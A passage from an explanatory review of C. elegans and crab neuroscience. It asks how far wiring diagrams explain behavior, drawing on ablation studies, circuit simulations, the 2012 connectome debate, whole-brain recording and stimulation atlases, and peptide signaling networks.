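Suppose cell 1 sends signals to cells 2 and 3 through connections of strength a₂₁ and a₃₁, and nothing else affects them. Then ẋ₂ = a₂₁x₁ and ẋ₃ = a₃₁x₁. The changes in cells 2 and 3 keep the same ratio whatever cell 1 does, so cell 1 cannot control them separately. In the same way, four neurons cannot independently control five muscles. The calculation does not require the strength of each connection, so it is well suited to a connectome.

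Yan and colleagues calculated that 89 of the 95 body muscles were independently controllable in the intact worm. They then removed each neuron class in turn and repeated the calculation. The number fell only when they removed the interneuron AVA, any of seven classes of motor neurons, or PDB, a single motor neuron. Biologists already associated AVA and the seven classes with movement, but nobody had tested PDB. In one part of the circuit, signals pass through five motor neurons to seven muscles, so the worm can control five of the muscles independently. Without PDB, it can control only four. When the researchers calculated control of the motor neurons instead of the muscles, removing AVB, AVD or PVC, the other three command interneurons, also reduced the number of cells the worm could control independently.

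Researchers tested the new prediction by killing the neuron PDB in 43 worms and comparing them with 35 mock-ablated ones. Worms normally make most of their deep turns, called omega turns, toward the underside. In the control group 82% of omega turns went that way, compared with 64% in worms without PDB. PDB connects directly to muscle, so it probably had some role in movement anyway, and the calculation did not predict the form of the defect. The model also concerned the response to touch, whereas the experiment recorded worms crawling freely on food.

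The calculation also made a less obvious prediction about the six DD motor neurons, which seem to have similar connections. Losing DD04, DD05 or DD06 alone would reduce control, but losing DD01, DD02 or DD03 alone would not. The team tested four of these neurons by killing each in a separate group of worms. Killing DD04 or DD05 reduced tail movement, while killing DD02 or DD03 had no significant effect. All four results agreed with the prediction, although the DD04 group contained only 18 worms.

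Most of the predictions survived when Yan and colleagues randomly added, deleted or rewired up to 100 connections. This robustness matters because many weak connections differ from worm to worm. The prediction for AVA was the least stable, even though ablation experiments leave little doubt that AVA matters. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate the neurons involved in two behaviors that start from the same sensory neurons and end at the same muscles.

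A computer can at least run ablations that no laboratory could. *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system* reports computational ablations of all 38,781 possible pairs of neurons and all 3,580,779 possible groups of three. This could be a practical way to look for neurons that substitute for each other, as the salt-sensing neurons did in the 1991 experiments.

### Recording a mating male

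Mating is the worm's most elaborate behavior. The male presses his tail against a hermaphrodite, slides along her body, turns at the ends, stops at the vulva and transfers sperm. He has a separate circuit for this, with more than 100 neurons in his tail. *The C. elegans Male Exercises Directional Control during Mating through Cholinergic Regulation* found that he controls his direction through the command interneurons, which the touch response also uses.

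Susoy, Hung and colleagues, in *Natural sensory context drives diverse brain-wide activity during C. elegans mating*, recorded 76 of the tail's neurons in seven males from the first search to the rest after mating. They trained a model on the activity of 46 neurons in six males, then used it to predict the seventh male's movements from his recorded neural activity. Averaged over which male was left out of training, the predictions accounted for 37% of the variation in the tail's speed and 16% of the variation in the position of the mating organs, with other measures in between. So the same neurons do much the same things in different males. The model did not use the wiring diagram.

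Susoy and colleagues found only a weak match between their recordings and the wiring diagram. Among pairs of neurons whose activity had an above-average positive correlation, 19% had a synapse between them, compared with 15% of pairs chosen at random. For the most strongly correlated pairs, the figure was 68%. The number of gap junctions between two neurons predicted their correlation better than the number of chemical synapses did, but neither predicted it well.

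The correlations also changed from one stage of mating to the next. Two sensory neurons, HOA and HOB, become active together when the male finds the vulva, and biologists had long thought they did similar jobs. During copulation, HOA becomes more active and HOB less active. Two males at the same stage had more similar patterns of correlation than one male at two different stages. Because these patterns change within minutes, a fixed wiring diagram cannot match them one to one.

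The contributions of the wiring diagram and of other methods differed from case to case:

| Case | From the wiring diagram | From other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Touch | A short list of possible interneurons | Ablation: the touch cells, the interneurons the response needs, and the direction each drives |
| Taste and smell | Exposed nerve endings and the neurons' partners | Ablation and genetics: which chemicals each neuron detects |
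| Search after losing food | Paths from sensory to motor neurons | Ablation: which cells start, suppress and shape turns |
| Loss of an odor | AWC's synapses onto AIB and AIY | Recording and mutants: when AWC is active, and the sign of each synapse |
| Clumping | RMG's gap junctions with sensory neurons | Genetics and ablation: where *npr-1* acts, and that clumping needs RMG |
| PDB and the DD neurons | The prediction that losing them would reduce muscle control | Ablation: confirmation, and the form of the defects |
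| Male mating | A list of synapses to compare with activity | Recording: each neuron's activity at each stage |

### Neurons without a known function

Emmons counts 46 classes of interneurons in the hermaphrodite, containing 81 neurons, and finds that the functions of 26 classes, or 57%, remain largely unknown. Biologists have learned a lot about the circuits for attraction to chemicals and for social behavior because they have good tests for those behaviors, but they know much less about the neurons that process signals from inside the worm's body.

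A neuron with a known function may have several others. Sar and colleagues list five well-studied circuits, two for crawling and three for sensing or navigation, which together include only 123 different neurons. PVC neurons appear in the circuits for forward crawling, touch and chemical sensing. Emmons found that more than half of the hermaphrodite's neurons outside the feeding organ have a demonstrated or possible sensory function, including many that biologists usually call motor neurons or interneurons.

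Some of the least studied neurons have the most connections. Thirteen classes of interneurons, not counting the command interneurons, run along the underside of the body. Together, their chemical synapses reach 59% of the worm's neurons directly and 98% within two steps. Emmons thinks they may form a second center for combining information, besides the nerve ring. He proposes more specific roles for many of them based on the connections that set each one apart, but warns that some of those connections come from a single worm and could be quirks of that worm or tracing errors.

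One of the thirteen, AVG, shows how hard it can be to settle such proposals. It connects to command interneurons, yet Emmons reports that killing it had little or no visible effect on the hermaphrodite's behavior. He suggests that it may be partly a supporting cell that guides other neurons as they grow. But *Sexually dimorphic architecture and function of a mechanosensory circuit in C. elegans* reports that, in tests of harsh touch to the tail, AVG helped to combine the touch signals.

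## One wiring diagram, several behaviors: the crab stomach circuit and the dispute of 2012

Ablation showed which of the worm's neurons a behavior needs, but rarely what those neurons were doing during the behavior. Physiologists who studied crabs and lobsters could record that kind of activity, and since the 1960s they have done so in a cluster of about 27 neurons that controls the stomach. By 2012, when neuroscientists were arguing in public about the value of connectomes, this cluster had become a good test of how much a known wiring diagram can explain, because physiologists could compare its wiring directly with its activity.

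### Two rhythms from about 27 neurons

The cluster is called the stomatogastric ganglion. *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits* reports that it has 26 to 30 neurons, depending on the species. These neurons produce two rhythms. The pyloric rhythm repeats about once a second and squeezes and widens the passage leading out of the stomach. The gastric mill rhythm repeats every 5 to 15 seconds and moves the teeth that grind food. According to *Coupling between fast and slow oscillator circuits in Cancer borealis is temperature-compensated*, the pyloric rhythm runs all the time, while the gastric mill rhythm starts when certain neurons outside the ganglion become active.

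Physiologists worked out the ganglion's connections by electrical recording, so their diagram contains information that electron micrographs lack. They know, for example, that all the chemical synapses between the ganglion's neurons are inhibitory. Gap junctions, which tend to make the neurons they connect active together, are also common. Some pairs of neurons both inhibit each other and share gap junctions, and the diagram does not show which effect is stronger.

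The pyloric rhythm begins with a neuron called AB, which spontaneously fires in bursts. Strong gap junctions make two PD neurons burst along with it. Together they inhibit and silence two other types of neuron, LP and PY. When the burst ends, LP and PY recover and fire bursts themselves, which is called postinhibitory rebound. LP recovers first because most of its inhibition comes through a fast synapse from AB, whereas more of PY's comes through a slow synapse from PD. PY then fires and helps to silence LP, and the next burst from AB and PD silences both. The cycle depends on the wiring, but also on AB's spontaneous bursts, the rebound and the different speeds of the synapses.

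Neuromodulators can change all of these. The review *Dopamine* lists that chemical's effects on the pyloric neurons' membrane currents, on the strength of their synapses, and on the part of the axon where impulses start. A synapse that has no effect under one mixture of modulators may have a strong effect under another. Modulators can also start or stop a whole circuit, change its speed, or shift the relative timing of its neurons.

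Some neurons switch from one rhythm to the other. In the crab *Cancer borealis*, the LPG neurons normally fire with the pyloric rhythm because gap junctions tie them to AB and PD. In *Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron*, experimenters bathed the ganglion in Gly1-SIFamide, a crustacean relative of the fly peptide SIFamide. Without gaining any connections, LPG then alternated between short bursts in time with the pyloric rhythm and longer ones in time with the gastric mill. The experimenters also had to silence LP, which the peptide excites. In a living crab, a neuron that delivers the peptide also releases glutamate, which inhibits LP.

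In 1996 Sharp, Skinner and Marder took two neurons from the ganglion that normally have no synapses with each other, and used a computer to inject the currents that mutual inhibition would have produced. The two cells took turns firing. The researchers could make this alternation much faster or slower by changing either the strength of the artificial synapses or the size of one of the cells' own membrane currents. The wiring did not determine the speed of the rhythm, even though the researchers had made it themselves and knew it completely.

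### Twenty million simulated circuits

A separate question is whether a normal rhythm requires particular synapse strengths and membrane currents. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) investigated this by simulating a simplified pyloric circuit with every combination of a range of settings. Their model had three cells: one for AB and PD together, one for LP, and one for all the PY neurons. Seven inhibitory synapses connected them, and the current through each was

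I = g × s × (V − E)

Here g is the strength of the synapse, and s is how far the sending neuron has activated it, from 0 to 1. V is the voltage of the receiving neuron, and E is the voltage the synapse pulls it toward. A connectome gives at most a rough hint of g and no values for the other terms.

Prinz and her co-authors gave each synapse five possible strengths, from zero to 100 nanosiemens (a unit of electrical conductance), and added a sixth for the three synapses onto PY. They also used five versions of the AB/PD cell, five of LP and six of PY, which differed in their membrane currents. The number of possible circuits was

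5⁴ × 6³ × (5 × 5 × 6) = 20,250,000

Most of the circuits failed to produce the rhythm. In some, one cell stayed silent or fired continuously, and in others PY fired before LP. Circuits with the same seven synapse strengths could fail in any of these ways or work normally, depending on which versions of the cells they contained. So even a connectome that included the exact strength of every synapse would not have been enough to predict the rhythm.

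The cells fired in the right order in 20% of the circuits. The researchers then compared these circuits with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 measures, including the length of the cycle and the gaps between bursts. Of all the simulated circuits, 452,516 (2.2%) fell within the normal range on all 15 measures.

These successful circuits differed widely in their settings. They included all 150 combinations of cells, and six of the seven synapses took every strength tested, including zero. The seventh, from LP to PY, was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the circuits. That synapse is also weak in real animals, which is some evidence that the model was realistic. To check whether their definition of a normal rhythm was too loose, the researchers picked one successful circuit and looked for others that matched it to within 10% on every measure. They found 633, and most of the synapses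 still varied over the full range.

Neuroscientists call this degeneracy, meaning that different combinations of settings produce nearly the same output. The settings still matter, since almost 98% of the circuits failed the lobster test. The values have to suit each other, and a change in one can compensate for a change in another. A simulation built from a connectome can therefore reproduce an animal's behavior with settings quite unlike the animal's own. The simulations of worms steering toward salt had the same problem.

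Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, challenged the inference from these models to real animals and questioned whether a database of simulations was a suitable way to study the problem. The objection is fair, because the simulations show only what a simplified circuit could do. But there was also some evidence from living tissue, where physiologists had measured individual membrane currents in the same identified neuron in different animals and found that they varied severalfold.

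Prinz and colleagues themselves suggested that many of the settings that succeeded in their test might fail in a real circuit, which has to work under many different modulators. Later simulations added the effects of dopamine and of a drug that blocks potassium channels. Only some of the circuits still behaved correctly, and even these differed widely in some of their properties. Circuits that behave the same in normal conditions may therefore respond differently when those conditions change, which matters to anyone who wants to control a circuit as well as predict its usual behavior.

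Animals may have ways of coping with these differences. *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output* reports that moderate doses of modulators acting together made the pyloric rhythms of different animals more alike. Another study, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, created 100 combinations of settings with similar output and disturbed each one. The circuits tolerated changes in their synapses better than changes in the cells' own currents. This is a problem for connectomes, because the images used to make them do not show those currents.

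### Roaming and dwelling in the worm

The worm also has behaviors that depend on modulators more than on synapses. A worm feeding on a lawn of bacteria switches between two states, roaming and dwelling. When roaming, it moves quickly and turns little, and when dwelling, it moves slowly, turns often and stays in a small area. Each state can last for minutes, and the worm may switch without a visible trigger.

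Flavell, Pokala and colleagues (2013), in *Serotonin and the Neuropeptide PDF Initiate and Extend Opposing Behavioral States*, looked for the cause by testing mutants. They left single worms from 57 mutant strains on a plate of food for 16 hours, then counted the grid squares each worm's tracks had entered. Worms without MOD-1, a serotonin receptor, explored more than normal worms, as did worms that could not make serotonin. Worms without the receptor for PDF, a neuropeptide, explored much less. Serotonin therefore favors dwelling, and PDF favors roaming.

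To find the source of the serotonin, the researchers deleted the gene for making it from one type of neuron at a time. This is more precise than ablation because the neuron survives with its synapses intact. The serotonin came from two types, NSM, in the feeding organ, and HSN, which controls egg laying. A third type that makes serotonin, ADF, did not contribute. The serotonin acts through MOD-1 to inhibit AIY, RIF and ASI, which all promote roaming.

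They then used light to switch the signals on and off in moving worms. After they stimulated the serotonin-producing neurons for one minute, 70% of roaming worms began to dwell, compared with 19% of controls. When they used light to imitate PDF's effect inside the cells that respond to it, 77% of dwelling worms began to roam, compared with 11% of controls. These experiments are stronger evidence than the results from mutants, which have lacked the signal all their lives and may have developed differently.

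The neurons involved have ordinary synapses and gap junctions, but Flavell and colleagues found that these did not match the routes taken by serotonin and PDF. They called the modulatory circuit "orthogonal" to the wiring diagram. All the neurons have fibers in or near the nerve ring, so the chemicals would need to diffuse only 100 to 200 micrometers. AVB, a command interneuron in the touch circuit, also releases PDF. It drives forward crawling within moments through its synapses, and the PDF it releases influences the worm's movements over a much longer time.

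The modulators don't fully explain the behavior either. Worms that lacked both MOD-1 and the PDF receptor still switched between roaming and dwelling, but neither state lasted long. In 2013 nobody knew which circuits produced these short states. A later study, *A neural circuit for flexible control of persistent behavioral states*, recorded the neurons and found that NSM is active during dwelling and silent during roaming, when AVB is more active. In worms without PDF signaling, NSM was sometimes active while AVB was active too. The recordings suggested that NSM and the neurons active during roaming inhibit each other, and that the modulators help keep the two states separate. Biologists have since measured peptide signaling much more widely in the worm.

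### The debate at Columbia

The argument over connectomes became public in 2012. In February, Sebastian Seung, a computational neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Connectome: How the Brain's Wiring Makes Us Who We Are*. On April 2, he debated Anthony Movshon, a neurophysiologist at New York University, before a full lecture hall at Columbia University. National Geographic's announcement, *The Great Brain Debate* (2012), asked whether neuroscience should divert people and money from other worthy goals to a large connectomics program.

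Seung argued, according to Hutton in *Brain Brawl*, that neuroscientists would best understand perception, memory and psychiatric disorders by tracing all the connections between neurons. A complete map might reveal the physical traces of memories, as well as wiring faults, which he called "connectopathies", behind autism or schizophrenia. He thought the need to publish the next paper and win the next grant kept neuroscientists from seeing the whole system. According to Scientific American's *The Age of Connectome*, he wanted machines that could automatically produce a circuit diagram from a sample of brain tissue. His immediate goal, much smaller than his book's subtitle suggests, was to map one cubic millimeter of mouse brain in his lifetime.

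The only complete connectome at the time was the worm's, and it gave little support to the claim that wiring makes an animal what it is. NeuroDojo's *Brainbrawl round-up* (2012) reports that Seung admitted in his book that the worm's neurobiology remained unsolved despite the map, but suggested that the worm might be a special case. In the debate he added that its neurons were hard to record from. Carl Zimmer, a science writer and one of the moderators, replied that this should not matter if Seung's hypothesis was true. Zimmer was right if the hypothesis is that wiring alone is enough. The difficulty of recording is a reasonable excuse only if the hypothesis is the weaker one that a map is useful only with recordings.

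Others doubted that the worm was a fair test, because many of its neurons do not fire the all-or-nothing electrical impulses, called spikes, that are common in other animals. That objection does not apply to the crab's stomach circuit, whose neurons do fire spikes. Physiologists had also been recording from these neurons for decades and knew which synapses were excitatory and which were inhibitory, but they still could not derive the rhythm from the wiring.

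NeuroDojo suggested the eye of the horseshoe crab as an example that supports Seung's view better. Haldan Keffer Hartline, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on it, traced the connections between its light receptors and showed how each receptor inhibits its neighbors, which sharpens the contrast at edges. Robert Barlow and colleagues later used the circuit to build a realistic model of the signals the eye sends to the brain. The model also showed that some puzzling synapses, through which neurons inhibit themselves, filter out flicker. But few other circuits are as uniform as this one. The eye has only one type of receptor, and the receptors are interchangeable, so most of the differences in what they do come from their connections.

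Movshon thought a connectome was the wrong kind of information to gather. It describes the individual connections of one animal, whereas he wanted to know the patterns of wiring and activity that different brains share. He also saw no clear way to work out from a list of connections what computation they carry out. Some memories might depend on molecular switches inside neurons and synapses, which a wiring diagram would miss. He preferred to leave the work to many small laboratories, each with its own hypotheses.

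He also used the worm as evidence. Scientific American quotes him as saying that understanding of the worm had "not been materially enhanced" by its connectome. The studies of touch and of the search for food contradict this, because both started from the diagram. Movshon also said that people had built many elegant experiments on the connectome, which is a kind of material help.

His claim that the connectome "by itself has not explained anything" was better supported, because in every well-understood worm circuit, researchers had also needed ablation, genetics or recordings. He was also right that nobody had a comprehensive model of how the worm's nervous system produces its behavior. That is a demanding standard, though, and the methods he preferred had not met it either.

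Bargmann, who was in the audience, told Scientific American that her laboratory consulted the wiring diagrams for every experiment to form hypotheses. Shawn Xu, a University of Michigan biologist whose laboratory had identified four light-sensing neurons in the worm, said that nearly every study of the worm's behavior had benefited from the map. In her careful defense, Bargmann credited the connectome with much of what was known about the worm's rapid behaviors. The next year, her laboratory reported that the important signals in roaming and dwelling, which are slow behaviors, did not follow the synapses.

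She did not support a huge connectome program. She argued that the human genome project had made sense because biologists already knew how to sequence DNA, but said of connectomes, "We are not quite good enough at reading them."

### Necessary but not sufficient

In 2013 Bargmann and Marder drew on the worm, the crab and the vertebrate retina to argue that each wiring diagram contains many possible circuits, and that modulators and the properties of the cells determine which of them is in use. They considered it a notable success that biologists had found a function for over 60% of the worm's neuron types. But nobody knew what most of the connections did, and early guesses about how signals flow through the diagram had been largely wrong. They used the existence of many possible circuits to explain these failures.

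The worm's ADL neurons detect a pheromone, and their chemical synapses make the worm avoid it. Their gap junctions with the hub neuron RMG have the opposite effect and promote clumping with other worms. The wiring diagram includes both sets of connections but does not show which will prevail. Similar features in the retina suggest that these are not peculiar to small animals. Around dawn, some retinal cells release dopamine, which closes gap junctions on the night-vision pathway and so reduces its influence on the signals sent to the brain.

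According to Scientific American, many researchers summarized this view by calling a connectome "necessary, but not sufficient". The crab experiments and the work on roaming and dwelling leave little doubt that it is insufficient. Whether it is necessary depends on the question. Chalfie said that without the diagram his team would not have known which cells in the touch circuit were connected. But physiologists mapped the crab's circuit by recording from it, and Flavell and colleagues found the roles of serotonin and PDF by testing mutants. Movshon returned to the point in a statement for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *CNS 2016 Debate*. He accepted that a circuit's form constrains its function, but called knowledge of form alone "neither necessary nor sufficient".

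Bargmann and Marder wanted new maps to come with other kinds of data. They asked for better ways to record activity, to detect modulators as their levels change, and to switch off a single connection without disturbing the rest of the cell. But they thought a simulation that included every connection would need an enormous number of assumptions about everything else, and might be as hard to understand as the brain itself. They expected collecting the data to be easier than making sense of it, because people are bad at reasoning about many nonlinear processes at once.

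## Recording and stimulating the whole worm brain

By 2016 several laboratories had met part of Bargmann and Marder's request by recording from much of the worm's brain at once. They used calcium imaging, with the fluorescent sensor in every neuron instead of a chosen few. But the glowing cells look much alike in these recordings, so identifying each neuron took expertise and a lot of time, and the identifications often remained doubtful. Researchers could not look up a neuron's connections in the wiring diagram without knowing which neuron it was.

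### Telling the neurons apart

Within each ganglion, the positions of the neurons' cell bodies vary from worm to worm, which makes neurons hard to identify by position alone. In *NeuroPAL*, Yemini, Lin and colleagues (2021) used color as well, engineering worms in which every neuron makes a characteristic mixture of three fluorescent proteins. Four distinguishable levels of each protein allow 64 colors, and the largest ganglia contain only about 30 neurons, so neighbors can always differ. To produce the mixtures, the team started with 133 genetic switches known to be active in particular neurons and settled by trial and error on a combination of 41. They left green free for the calcium sensor. Their software correctly identified 86% of the head's neurons, compared with 50% using position alone.

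The researchers recorded neural activity in 21 heads and 21 tails while washing strong salt water and two attractive odors over the worms' noses in ten-second pulses. Six interneurons with no known function responded to the salt. Neurons throughout the pharynx responded to both salt and odors, even though only one class of interneuron connects the pharynx to the rest of the nervous system by synapses.

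With the neurons identified, Yemini and colleagues could also compare activity with wiring across the whole brain. For each pair of neurons, they compared the strength of the correlation in activity with the number of synapses in the published maps. They ignored whether a correlation was positive or negative, because the maps do not show whether a connection is excitatory or inhibitory. In the head, gap junctions accounted for 2.8% of the variation in the correlations, and chemical synapses for 0.5%. The figures for the tail were about as low. Rescaling the synapse counts, dropping poorly sampled neurons and analyzing only the periods with or without a stimulus did not raise the figures much. Each stimulus also produced its own pattern of correlations, although the wiring had presumably not changed.

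Yemini told The Transmitter, in *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, that the finding was "very controversial" at the time. Some neuroscientists could not believe it, while others thought it no stranger than the difference between hardware and software. Yemini also described unpublished data in which wiring differences between males and hermaphrodites did not match the differences in their brain activity.

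### Shared inputs and hub neurons

A correlation between two neurons is weak evidence about the synapses between them, since a third neuron may be driving both. Uzel, Kato and Zimmer (2022), in *A set of hub neurons and non-local connectivity features*, compared correlations in the worm's spontaneous activity with many features of the wiring. Direct connections poorly predicted which neurons would be active together, and gap junctions were only slightly better predictors than chemical synapses. Similar inputs to the two neurons and certain patterns of connection among three neurons were more informative.

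Synapse counts added nothing to these predictions. "For a pair of neurons, it only mattered if they were connected or not," Zimmer said in the Simons Foundation's *New Efforts to Relate Brain Structure and Function Reveal Surprising Properties* (2022). This casts doubt on using the number of synapses as a stand-in for connection strength, as most simulations of the worm do.

Many of the informative patterns involved hub neurons, which have unusually many connections. Uzel and colleagues disrupted correlations across the whole brain by inhibiting several hubs at once. The very low percentages from 2021 therefore show that a neuron's direct connections, taken one pair at a time, are poor predictors of which other neurons it will be active with, not that the wiring is irrelevant to the worm's activity.

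A neuron's relation to behavior can also change. In *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans*, Atanas, Kim and colleagues (2023) recorded brain activity and several behaviors at the same time, then modeled how each neuron's activity related to what the worm was doing. Many neurons reflected more than one behavior. Some tracked the worm's current movements, while others combined its movements over the recent past. When the worm's behavioral state changed, many neurons changed how they represented behavior, much as neurons in the crab's stomach circuit change rhythms under different modulators. The researchers marked these flexible neurons on the connectome, but the connectome alone would not have shown when they switch.

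### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Correlations do not show which neuron affects which, and they reveal little about quiet neurons. An experimenter can avoid both problems by activating a neuron and recording how the others respond. Biologists have been able to activate worm neurons with light since 2005, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, but at first they did this only in selected circuits.

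Andrew Leifer's laboratory at Princeton University wanted to know why a worm in the middle of a turn ignores a touch that would normally make it back away. Leifer told the Simons Foundation that tracing the circuits for touch and turning in the wiring diagram led into a "dense web of anatomical connections" in which nobody could tell which paths mattered. His group kept having the same problem with other circuits, so it decided to measure the connections throughout the brain.

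Randi, Sharma and colleagues made a new strain of worm for *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). Its neurons had Yemini's colors, a calcium sensor and a protein that activates the cell in purple light. The blue light used for imaging did not trigger this protein, so the researchers could record the brain without stimulating it. They aimed a laser spot about the size of one neuron at a chosen cell for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, just long enough to cause a response similar to one caused by an odor. Every 30 seconds they moved to another neuron, in mostly random order. They recorded 113 worms, which were awake but unable to crawl, for up to 40 minutes each.

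Together, these recordings covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head, with between 1 and 59 trials per pair. The researchers called a pair functionally connected if stimulating the first neuron produced a consistent response in the second. They set the threshold so that no more than about 5% of accepted connections should be false. Only 1,310 pairs, or about 6% of those recorded, met it.

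Randi and colleagues used a separate test to decide which of the other 94% of pairs were functionally non-connected, and many pairs passed neither test. Some of these showed what looked like clear responses in individual trials, but not often enough to rule out chance. The 6% is therefore a minimum. The 11% of functional connections found to be inhibitory is also a minimum, because inhibition is visible only in a neuron that was already active.

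A functional connection can also be indirect, since a signal may pass through several neurons before it reaches the one that responds. The shortest route through the wiring diagram between two functionally connected neurons averaged 2.1 steps. Pairs of neurons joined by a synapse were more likely to be functionally connected than pairs without one, and the likelihood fell as the route grew longer. But a large fraction of the pairs joined by a synapse were functionally non-connected.

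The wiring and other anatomical evidence sometimes correctly predicted the effect of stimulating a neuron. For example, stimulating SAADL, a neuron associated with turning, inhibited the sensory neuron OLLR. SAADL synapses onto OLLR and releases acetylcholine, which usually excites cells, but OLLR has a receptor that lets in chloride when acetylcholine binds to it. Biologists had predicted the inhibition from the gene for that receptor.

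The researchers found an inhibitory connection between a neuron in the touch circuit and a neuron in the turning circuit, although no synapse joins the two. The connection suggests how turning could interfere with the response to touch. Leifer said his group had not known about it.

### Predictions from the wiring diagram

To test the wiring diagram fairly against these measurements, Randi and colleagues built a connectome-constrained simulation in which signals could spread along every path in the map. Synapse counts alone would not have been a fair comparison because they describe only direct connections. The researchers took the strength of each connection from synapse counts and its sign from gene expression, and made common assumptions about how quickly neurons respond. They then stimulated each simulated neuron and compared the responses with those of real worms.

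The simulation had some success. Pairs that it predicted would respond strongly did tend to have larger measured responses. But when the researchers compared the sizes of the responses across all pairs, they found fairly poor agreement. Their measure was

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average response)

R² is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for a guess that ignores the wiring and gives every pair the average response. The simulation scored below 0, even after the researchers chose the best single factor for converting its predicted voltages into changes in brightness.

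One possible reason is that the estimated signs and strengths were wrong. For example, the sensory neuron AFD has the molecular machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate, but it excites AIY by releasing a peptide. The team therefore replaced their estimates with the signs and strengths that best fitted the measurements, without adding any connections missing from the wiring diagram. Agreement improved but remained poor.

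This second result is harder to explain away, but it does not prove that signals travel outside the wiring. The model still made simplifying assumptions about timing and how neurons respond, and Randi and colleagues acknowledged that wrong assumptions would add to the disagreement. They also had evidence that did not depend on a model, including the many pairs of neurons with a synapse but no functional connection.

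### Signals without synapses

Randi and colleagues next looked for signals that the connectome leaves out. Neurons store peptides and chemicals such as serotonin in dense-core vesicles, which often release their contents away from synapses. The researchers repeated the stimulation experiment in 18 worms that lacked a protein these vesicles need for release, because of a mutation in the gene *unc-31*. Many functional connections remained, as expected if they depended on synapses, but a smaller proportion of pairs of neurons were connected. The mutants' responses matched the wiring diagram better than the other worms' responses did, but still not well.

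The clearest case was RID, a neuron with only a few weak outgoing synapses. The simulation predicted that stimulating RID would not affect three types of sensory neurons, URX, ADL and AWB. All three responded strongly in ordinary worms and weakly or not at all in the mutants. These sensory neurons also have receptors for peptides that RID makes. Signals could in principle have reached them through synapses, but the shortest routes depended on single contacts that appear in only one of four mapped worms.

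The team found 53 other examples, pairs of neurons that were functionally connected in ordinary worms but passed the test for being non-connected in the mutants. Passing that test is stronger evidence than merely lacking a significant response in the smaller group of mutants, because the researchers had to show that the response was missing. As with other mutants, though, some of these worms' synaptic connections may also have developed differently.

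Signals between these 53 pairs were about as fast as signals between functionally connected pairs in general. Extrasynaptic signaling had been better known for slow effects, such as keeping a worm roaming or dwelling for minutes. Randi and colleagues found that it could also directly activate another neuron within seconds, and sometimes in less than a second. They suggested that peptides may work this quickly only because the worm is so small, since they would have farther to diffuse in a larger brain.

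If these signals matter, measured responses should predict the brain's ordinary activity better than the connectome does. The team tested this with recordings of spontaneous activity in immobilized worms that lacked the light-activated protein. Synapse counts alone poorly predicted the correlations between neurons' activity. The connectome-constrained simulation did somewhat better, and a simulation based on the measured responses did best.

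### A map of possible peptide signals

The atlas showed only the signals that appeared in its recordings. Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, tried to work out which peptide signals are possible. They drew a connection from one neuron to another if the first had an active gene for a peptide and the second had an active gene for a matching receptor. They took the matches from an earlier laboratory screen of more than 55,000 peptide-receptor combinations, accepting 92 pairs of peptide and receptor genes in which the peptide activated the receptor at low concentrations.

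They also had to decide how far a peptide can travel. Cells with a receptor often do not lie next to cells that make its peptide, which suggests that peptides can reach neurons that don't touch the releasing cell. For instance, only the ASG neurons make a peptide called CAPA-1, and their fibers lie in one of the four layers of the nerve ring, but neurons in all four layers have its receptor. The researchers therefore used two versions of the map. One allowed signals between neurons with fibers in the same bundle, and the other allowed signals between neurons with fibers in the same region of the body.

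The first, more cautious version of the peptide network contained 34% of all possible connections and the second contained 44%, compared with only 2.5% for the chemical synapses in the wiring diagram. Among the pairs connected by peptides, no more than about 5% also had a chemical synapse. That figure understates the overlap between the two networks because there are so many more peptide connections. The researchers counted 1,522 pairs with both kinds of connection and about 2,300 synaptic connections in total, so roughly two-thirds of the pairs joined by a synapse may also exchange peptides.

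Peptides also connect neurons that look isolated in the wiring diagram. CAN neurons have no chemical synapses, but they have peptide connections to and from much of the nervous system. In the second version of the map, every class of neuron in the pharynx receives at least 90% of its peptide connections from outside the pharynx.

A connection in this map means only that signaling is possible, not that the first neuron releases the peptide or that enough of it arrives, and it does not show what effect the peptide has. Randi and colleagues noted that most of their 53 candidate pairs had matching peptides and receptors, but a third or more of all pairs match, so many of the 53 would do so by chance. A more specific prediction held up. Researchers had identified AVD as a peptide hub whose cells could respond to their own peptides. AVD appeared often among the 53 pairs, and stimulating the right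 AVD neuron activated the left one in ordinary worms but not in the mutants.

### Wiring and signaling as networks

Two networks can differ in many individual connections and still have the same overall organization. Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, tested whether this was true of the worm's wiring diagram and stimulation atlas. They reduced both to tables of yes-or-no connections between the same 188 head neurons, with 3,250 connections in the wiring table and 1,151 in the signaling table. They then used an algorithm to group neurons with similar patterns of connection into communities.

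The algorithm divided the wiring into 20 communities and the signaling into six. Most of the six were scattered across many of the 20. If the two networks had the same broad organization, each of the six should have corresponded to one or more of the 20. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match, the two groupings scored 0.105. Forcing the algorithm to find the same number of communities in both networks lowered the score almost to zero.

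The pharynx was the exception, forming its own community in both networks, probably because so few synapses lead out of it. Even so, its neurons exchanged signals with the rest of the head much more than expected from the wiring.

The two networks also had different hubs. Each contained a "rich club", a set of highly connected neurons that also connect heavily to one another. Of the 16 neurons in the signaling network's rich club, only AVEL and AVER, which drive backward movement, also belonged to the wiring diagram's rich club. A neuron's number of connections in one network correlated only weakly with its number in the other (r = 0.22). Connections in the wiring diagram tend to run from sensory neurons to interneurons to motor neurons, but the signaling network had no such clear direction.

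Some of the difference may come from gaps in the data. Pairs that the atlas could not classify counted as having no connection, and neurons recorded more often tended to have more functional connections (r = 0.71). Dvali and colleagues argued that this could not fully explain which neurons were hubs. Their main results also held when they used stricter criteria for both networks or gave the two networks equal proportions of connections. These checks make it unlikely that the whole difference is an artifact.

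### A model restricted to real connections

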